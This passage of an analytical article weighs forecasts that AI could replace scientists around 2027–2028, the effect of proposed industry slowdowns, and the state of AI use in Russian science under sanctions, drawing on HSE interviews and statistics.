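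Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks C has probably risen, because a company whose researchers work faster would want to give them more chips. Setting C to 2 in the formula halves the necessary speed-up to about 3.1. He also distrusts the staff figures, which came from informal emoji polls. He calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers even 7 times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models.

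When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to use the newest AI rather than GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. That figure understates AI's total effect because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows how uncertain this part of the forecast is.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026) reports that Sentinel, a group of forecasters who look for warning signs of global catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Under the same headline on Defense One, Croxton (2026) connects the new forecasts with AI that speeds up research, potentially in a runaway loop. If Sentinel relied on the same evidence as the AI Futures Project, its forecast adds little independent support. Judging whether "superhuman AI" has arrived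 also requires a definition of the term.

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times within a year. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had pushed his dates back around the start of 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Revising in both directions is a good sign in a forecaster, but it also suggests that the 2027 date could move again by spring.

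Others who take the METR report seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

### Why others expect a longer wait

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) gave much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked them in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was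 2047.

The institute's definition is a good model for a checkable claim. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the standard covers every such occupation, AI could do a biologist's desk work long before it met the standard in all the others, so the panel's 2050 date is not a forecast of when AI will replace scientists. Asking the panel the same question about biologists alone would give a date for biology.

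A lack of data is one reason to expect a long wait. An AI company can score a new training method whenever it likes, but nobody has a comparable supply of examples showing which biology projects were worth doing. Tadepalli argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about getting from there to AI that beats experts in other fields. He finds it generally plausible that tasks without clear answers will hold AI back, but says he has not thought about it nearly enough to take a firm position.

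How soon AI could replace scientists also depends on its reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can handle software engineering tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's standard set when the results are easy and inexpensive to check, but only a half or a third as long when the tasks are chosen at random from work inside AI companies. So a model that succeeds half the time on standard two-hour tasks might do a week's work if a program can check it, but only about an hour of a typical employee's work. Much of a scientist's work is more like the employee's than like work a program can check.

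Institutions may also be slow to adopt AI. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told the Irish Examiner that having a superintelligent computer for military work doesn't mean you can integrate it into twenty years of strategic documents. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. In science, ethics committees and drug regulators would have to decide what they accept from an AI agent. This is a good reason to expect research jobs to disappear slowly, but a weaker reason to expect AI to lack the ability to do them. A new company could also adopt agents without having to persuade an old university.

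Earlier forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress, which counts against the late dates. In 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened in July 2025, according to Gizmodo. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

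The 2026 panel made the same mistake. Its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take people 3 hours and 24 minutes, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, twice the figure from the start of the survey.

The short forecasts also have a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Their scenario therefore overestimated the pace of progress, whereas the panel underestimated it. Both records mostly concern measurable abilities and are of little help in predicting when laboratories will trust an agent with a whole project.

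### From AI research to other sciences

AI could replace AI researchers years before it replaces biologists, because an AI researcher's experiments are programs that agents can run themselves. Some forecasters think the delay would be short. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a scenario in which AI that codes better than any person does much of the work of building its successor. That successor is better at the remaining research and builds a still better AI. Most of the gains come from using existing computing power more efficiently, so progress doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. Within months or years, the AI is far better than people at other intellectual work, including the desk work of biology.

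This loop could stall in two ways. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so that faster research doesn't speed up progress. Or the AI may become very good at AI research but remain mediocre at biology, because its own experiments contain little information about cells. Someone would then have to collect that data first, which can't be done faster than the cells grow and react.

A supporter of the short forecasts can reply that better AI needs fewer experiments, because it might learn more from old papers and choose tests that rule out several hypotheses at once. This seems right for many laboratory questions. But finding out whether a leukaemia drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, however well the study is designed.

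An agent with good enough judgement could supervise such a trial, but slow experiments also delay the evidence that it supervises well. A hospital that wants to see agents complete several trials before trusting them would have to wait well into the 2030s, even if the agents were good enough in 2028.

In the meantime, automated AI research could increase the demand for other scientists. If better models produced ten times as many promising drug candidates, laboratories would need more people to test them until robots or agents could take over. AI companies might then lay off researchers while biology institutes hired more, in which case Chernyshenko's forecast would be false for AI researchers but true for biologists.

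### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed, among other rules, that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

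Such a wait would delay progress by less than its full length. If each new model doubles the pace of research, a company that keeps using the old model during a 90-day wait makes the progress that the new one would have made in 45 days, so it loses 45 days. If three such models separate today's AI from a superhuman AI researcher, the total delay is 135 days, and a date of mid-September 2027 moves to late January 2028. Outside testing and government power to block risky training could add much more. A full pause, which Amodei opposes and Lifland and colleagues consider ideal, would add at least its own length to the delay.

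Governments may act without the companies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a major government will restrict an AI release by 2030. But a restriction on releases might not slow research, because companies use models internally before they release them. A law in one country also would not bind laboratories in another.

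A slowdown would probably delay the replacement of AI researchers more than the replacement of biologists. Laboratories could keep installing robots, collecting data and learning to use their existing models, and these may be the slower steps in biology anyway.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumed that nobody would slow AI development substantially, so a long pause in 2027 would leave it untested. Chernyshenko attached no such condition. If a pause kept scientists in their roles, his forecast would be correct, even if AI could otherwise have replaced them.

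## What Russian science has to work with

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are mostly about a few American companies with enormous computing power. Some of the scientists Chernyshenko oversees in Russia cannot pay for those companies' models and share a handful of chips. If agents are changing the mechanics of research, as he said, the change may reach Russian laboratories later or in a weaker form.

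### The products Chernyshenko listed

The Russian examples in the coverage of Chernyshenko's speech are software. According to RIA Novosti, he said Russia's AI research centres had registered about 30 programs, including generative AI, large language models and "narrow" AI, which handles one kind of task. Kashevarova adds two examples. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) has created a "digital universe", a virtual environment where users can change the conditions under which objects move. AIRI, a Moscow institute with close ties to Sber, has developed compact models that Chernyshenko said find answers twice as fast as large ones.

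A developer in Russia can register a program with the patent office, which records who holds the rights but does not test how well the program works. The digital ministry keeps a separate register of domestic software, which mainly helps companies sell to the state. Neither register shows that a scientist has discovered anything with the program. The two reports don't specify which register Chernyshenko meant or list the 30 programs. Better evidence would be papers in which researchers outside the centres used the software and found something new.

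Chernyshenko stressed another measure of success, how quickly the programs reach companies. This is a sensible aim for centres that the Economic Development Ministry selects by competition, but it is not much use for judging laboratories. The government chose the first six centres, including MIPT and HSE, in 2021 and added 13 research teams in 2025. Federal grants pay for much of the work, and companies contribute. The coverage of the speech doesn't include the funding amounts or the targets, so it is hard to tell whether 30 programs is a lot. If the first six centres had produced all 30, each would have averaged about one program per year.

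The claim about AIRI's models is also hard to judge. Other things being equal, a model half the size needs about half the computation for each word it generates, so a compact model ought to be faster. Keeping it accurate is the difficult part. Suppose a large model answers a chemist's question in ten seconds and is right 90 times in 100, while a compact one takes five seconds and is right 80 times in 100. Over 100 questions, the compact model saves her about eight minutes but gives her ten more wrong answers, any of which could waste a week of her laboratory work.

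MIPT's simulator could help engineers test a drone or train a robot. A scientist could learn from it too, but only what follows from the physical laws its makers programmed in. As described, neither product is an agent that does research, and Chernyshenko did not present them as such. The newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta had warned in July, in *Российская наука берет на вооружение цифровые мозги* (2026), that high involvement in the technology agenda does not guarantee real scientific results.

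### How widely scientists use AI

Streltsova, Yudin and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in their report for HSE, *ИИ в российской науке* ("AI in Russian science"), which combines official statistics with interviews. The table shows the share of organisations that used AI in 2024 and the change since 2023 in percentage points.

| Organisations using AI | Russia | European Union |
|---|---|---|
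| Research organisations | 6.1% (−0.1) | 40.3% (+13.0) |
| All organisations in the statistics | 5.8% (−0.4) | 13.5% (+5.5) |

The share for Russian universities was somewhat higher, at 14.8%, up 3.1 points. The European and Russian columns are not fully comparable, because the European figures cover the business sector and the Russian ones presumably include many state institutes. Still, European research organisations were three times as likely to use AI as the average organisation, while Russian ones were hardly more likely than average.

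These figures count organisations, so they may miss a biologist who translates an abstract with ChatGPT on her own account. Streltsova and colleagues interviewed 30 leading Russian scientists between June and October 2025, and the interviews suggest that there are many like her. The scientists thought that many of their colleagues had some basic experience with AI, but that its use in Russian science was limited and uneven. One linguist said she did not feel that the age of AI had begun.

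The 30 probably use AI more than most of their colleagues. The team sent nearly 400 personal invitations, and many who declined said they had no experience with AI or did not feel expert enough. But senior scientists may not know everything their laboratories do. A Moscow biologist admitted that his students use AI on his behalf.

For everyday work, the scientists mostly used chatbots to translate and edit papers, search the literature and write short programs. Their most impressive examples involved specialised neural networks. An astrophysicist needed to pick 6,000 galaxies out of six million. A medical researcher who studies kidney cancer said that measuring the six million cells on twenty slides from a single patient now takes "two clicks". An archaeologist built a network that finds points on the outline of an ancient vessel in ten seconds instead of five minutes.

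In each case, a scientist chose the question and the network did one step. None of the scientists quoted describes an agent carrying a project from one step to the next. This supports Chernyshenko's remark that scientists have begun to use the tools, but not his stronger claim about agents, at least for Russia in 2025. The interviews ended a year before he spoke, and agents have improved greatly since, so this evidence may already be out of date.

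### Foreign models and Russian ones

The scientists preferred foreign models. They mentioned ChatGPT most often, followed by the Chinese DeepSeek, the American search service Perplexity, and then Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. The scientists complained that the Russian models were poor at translating into English, searching the web and drawing images, and that they made things up more often than foreign ones. An engineer in Nizhny Novgorod liked a Russian tool for correcting grammar and punctuation but found the Russian models weaker at nearly everything else he needed.

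English matters so much to these scientists because they publish in it. A physicist said her group used to pay proofreaders and was no longer at a disadvantage to British and American authors. A mathematician thought the Russian models handled Russian quite well and were weaker than their rivals mainly in English.

HSE prepared the report under a state assignment and has its own state-backed AI centre, so it had little reason to exaggerate the faults of Russian models. But the complaints are opinions, and nobody gave the models the same tasks and compared the results. In a fair test of translation, editors would mark a hundred translated papers without knowing which model produced each one. That test would still not show how well GigaChat plans an experiment. The interviews show only that a small group of productive scientists found Russian models less useful in 2025.

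### Payments, chips and supplies

Sanctions make it difficult to pay for the models that scientists prefer. An economist at a Moscow institute told Streltsova and colleagues that she and her coworkers rely on free versions because the institute is under sanctions and cannot pay for any foreign service. Free versions may be enough for translating an abstract, but companies usually charge for agents that work for hours, which use far more computing power. The restrictions therefore most limit access to the "powerful models with agentic scenarios" that Chernyshenko talked about.

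A laboratory could avoid the payment problem by downloading a model with published parameters, such as DeepSeek's, and running it on its own machines, if it had enough chips. A medical researcher in Moscow said that his laboratory has a server with four L40S graphics cards. Each costs about a million roubles (roughly $12,000), and delivery takes half a year. He said that universities such as Stanford and Princeton have hundreds or thousands of such cards.

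Four cards are not enough for a large model. DeepSeek's main model of early 2025 had 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An L40S holds 48 gigabytes, so the four cards hold 192, and the parameters alone would fill fourteen cards. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill seven cards and leave almost no room for the computation. The laboratory would have to use a smaller model, so compact models like AIRI's could be valuable if they are accurate enough.

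A linguist said that training her team's neural network used to take five days to two weeks on their own computers and now takes two hours on a good server. But she knew of only a few places in Russia where researchers can train such networks.

Even unlimited chips would not remove the delays in the laboratory. A biologist in St Petersburg said his group currently cannot buy instruments or supplies. In the leukaemia project, making the desk work ten times faster cut the total time from 100 days to 64, a speed-up of 1.56 times. If the project first had to wait 60 days for the drug to arrive, the same agents would cut the total from 160 days to 124, a speed-up of 1.29 times.

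Data can be just as scarce. One group of neurologists has only 200 brain scans that experts have analysed by hand. Each scan took eight hours, so the full set took the equivalent of about 40 weeks of full-time work for one expert. Another scientist who looked at the data thought there was too little to train a neural network. Russian scientists also complained far more often about short, fragmented grants than about the amount of money. One mathematician said his colleagues can't drop everything to build an AI tool when they have papers to write and grants to report on.

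### Sovereign models and the strategy to 2036

Putin wants to reduce Russia's dependence on foreign technology by building more of it at home. At AI Journey on 26 November he said that Russia would continue to bet on "sovereign" foundation models, RT reported. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular uses, and it is sovereign if a country can train and run it without anyone else's permission. Putin also said that Russia must not end up cut off from AI technology by others, according to Vedomosti. The economist whose institute cannot buy a subscription is already partly cut off from it.

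Putin also proposed a new version of the national AI strategy, which would run to 2036. He signed the first in 2019 and updated it in 2024, and both versions ran to 2030, according to Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026). Kommersant writes that he wants to "adjust" the national action plan, but Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* on Vesti, quotes him as proposing to "approve" it. "Approve" fits better with what Vesti reported in a headline two days earlier, that a national plan for introducing AI was ready.

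The other measures Putin announced that day included data centres built by the state and private companies, large and small nuclear power stations for AI, and more digitised data for training Russian models. These could eventually help scientists, but nuclear power stations take years to build, and data centres need chips that Russia struggles to buy. The measures are unlikely to change much in laboratories within the period that "very soon" covers.

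Scientists instead wanted the state to pay for subscriptions and help them reach blocked foreign platforms. They considered it pointless either to ban AI in research or to force anyone to use it. Putin warned about the risks of "shadow" use of AI at work, according to the magazine Profil's *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ...* (2026). That could easily include a scientist uploading a draft to ChatGPT from a personal account. One physicist already calls the question of which documents she may upload a "grey area".

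Scientists would lose tools they consider better if the government pushed them towards Russian models, but if they kept using those tools, a foreign company or government could cut off their access. Running published Chinese models on Russian servers would be a reasonable compromise, because nobody abroad could switch them off, though Russia would still depend on Chinese developers for improvements.

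Putin also said that AI in the workplace could help Russia overcome the limits of its population, Vedomosti reported. A government short of workers may welcome some of the replacement that scientists fear, and it is unclear whether Putin would make an exception for research.

### A threat or a help?

Russian scientists have argued about this at length in Troitsky Variant, a newspaper published by scientists and science journalists. Oleg Gubarev's article "Artificial intelligence as a threat to scientific activity" had drawn nearly 400 comments by June 2026, though not all were about AI. Poddiakov responded with the article he had mostly left to DeepSeek, and in its title he called AI the "rose" of scientific activity.

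His example was an experiment by Gowers, who suspected that models often succeed by finding and combining what people already know. Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro open problems about sums of whole numbers, with no mathematical hints. In 17 minutes the model replaced an exponential upper bound with a quadratic one, which is the best possible. For n = 20, an exponential bound such as 2ⁿ is about a million, while n² is 400. The model then improved the bound in a harder version of the problem. A mathematician who checked that result called the idea original, and Gowers compared the work to a good chapter of a doctoral thesis. These details come from DeepSeek's summary, and Gowers's own post is a more reliable source for them.

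In September the newspaper published a more sceptical survey, *ИИ в науке* (2026), by Ilya Belykh. For each use of AI, he asks what would happen without the model. The only instrument among his examples that would stop working is the nanopore sequencer, which reads DNA as a noisy electric current that a neural network turns into letters. Wherever the result was a scientific claim, a person made the final judgement. Belykh also complains that journalists call ordinary statistical methods "AI", a point several scientists also made in the HSE interviews.

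Belykh's question is a good way to find out how much science depends on AI. It is less useful for judging whether AI can replace scientists, because a laboratory could manage without a model that does a scientist's work, just as it could manage without a calculator. Testing that would mean removing the scientist and seeing whether the research continued. Belykh notes that he looked at particular tasks, not the whole path from a question to a result.

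He also points out that when a company withdraws a version of a model that runs on its servers, nobody can exactly repeat the work done with it. A Russian group that loses access to a foreign model has the same problem, even if the model is still running elsewhere.

The scientists in the HSE interviews saw AI only as a tool, not as the equal partner that Sergeev later described. A chemist in Bashkortostan said it could produce ideas within existing knowledge but would never go beyond it. A physicist said ChatGPT would never have moved from classical to quantum physics. That may be true, but hardly any human physicists made that step either. Most scientists spend their careers working within an established theory, so a model that could do only that kind of work might still replace many of them.

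They worried more about losing skills. One medical researcher said that his master's student could no longer write connected text and was thinking in bullet points like ChatGPT's. In December 2026 the physicist Walter Pogosov told a conference at MIPT that young physicists who hand even simple calculations to AI find it harder to learn to derive formulas themselves. *Формулу вывела нейросеть* (Life.ru, 2026) reports that he considers the risk greatest in theoretical and mathematical physics.

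The engineer in Nizhny Novgorod predicted that within five years, people whose work AI can do will "definitely" lose out to younger colleagues who use it well. He and Pogosov could both be right if the young scientists who come out ahead never learned to derive a formula.
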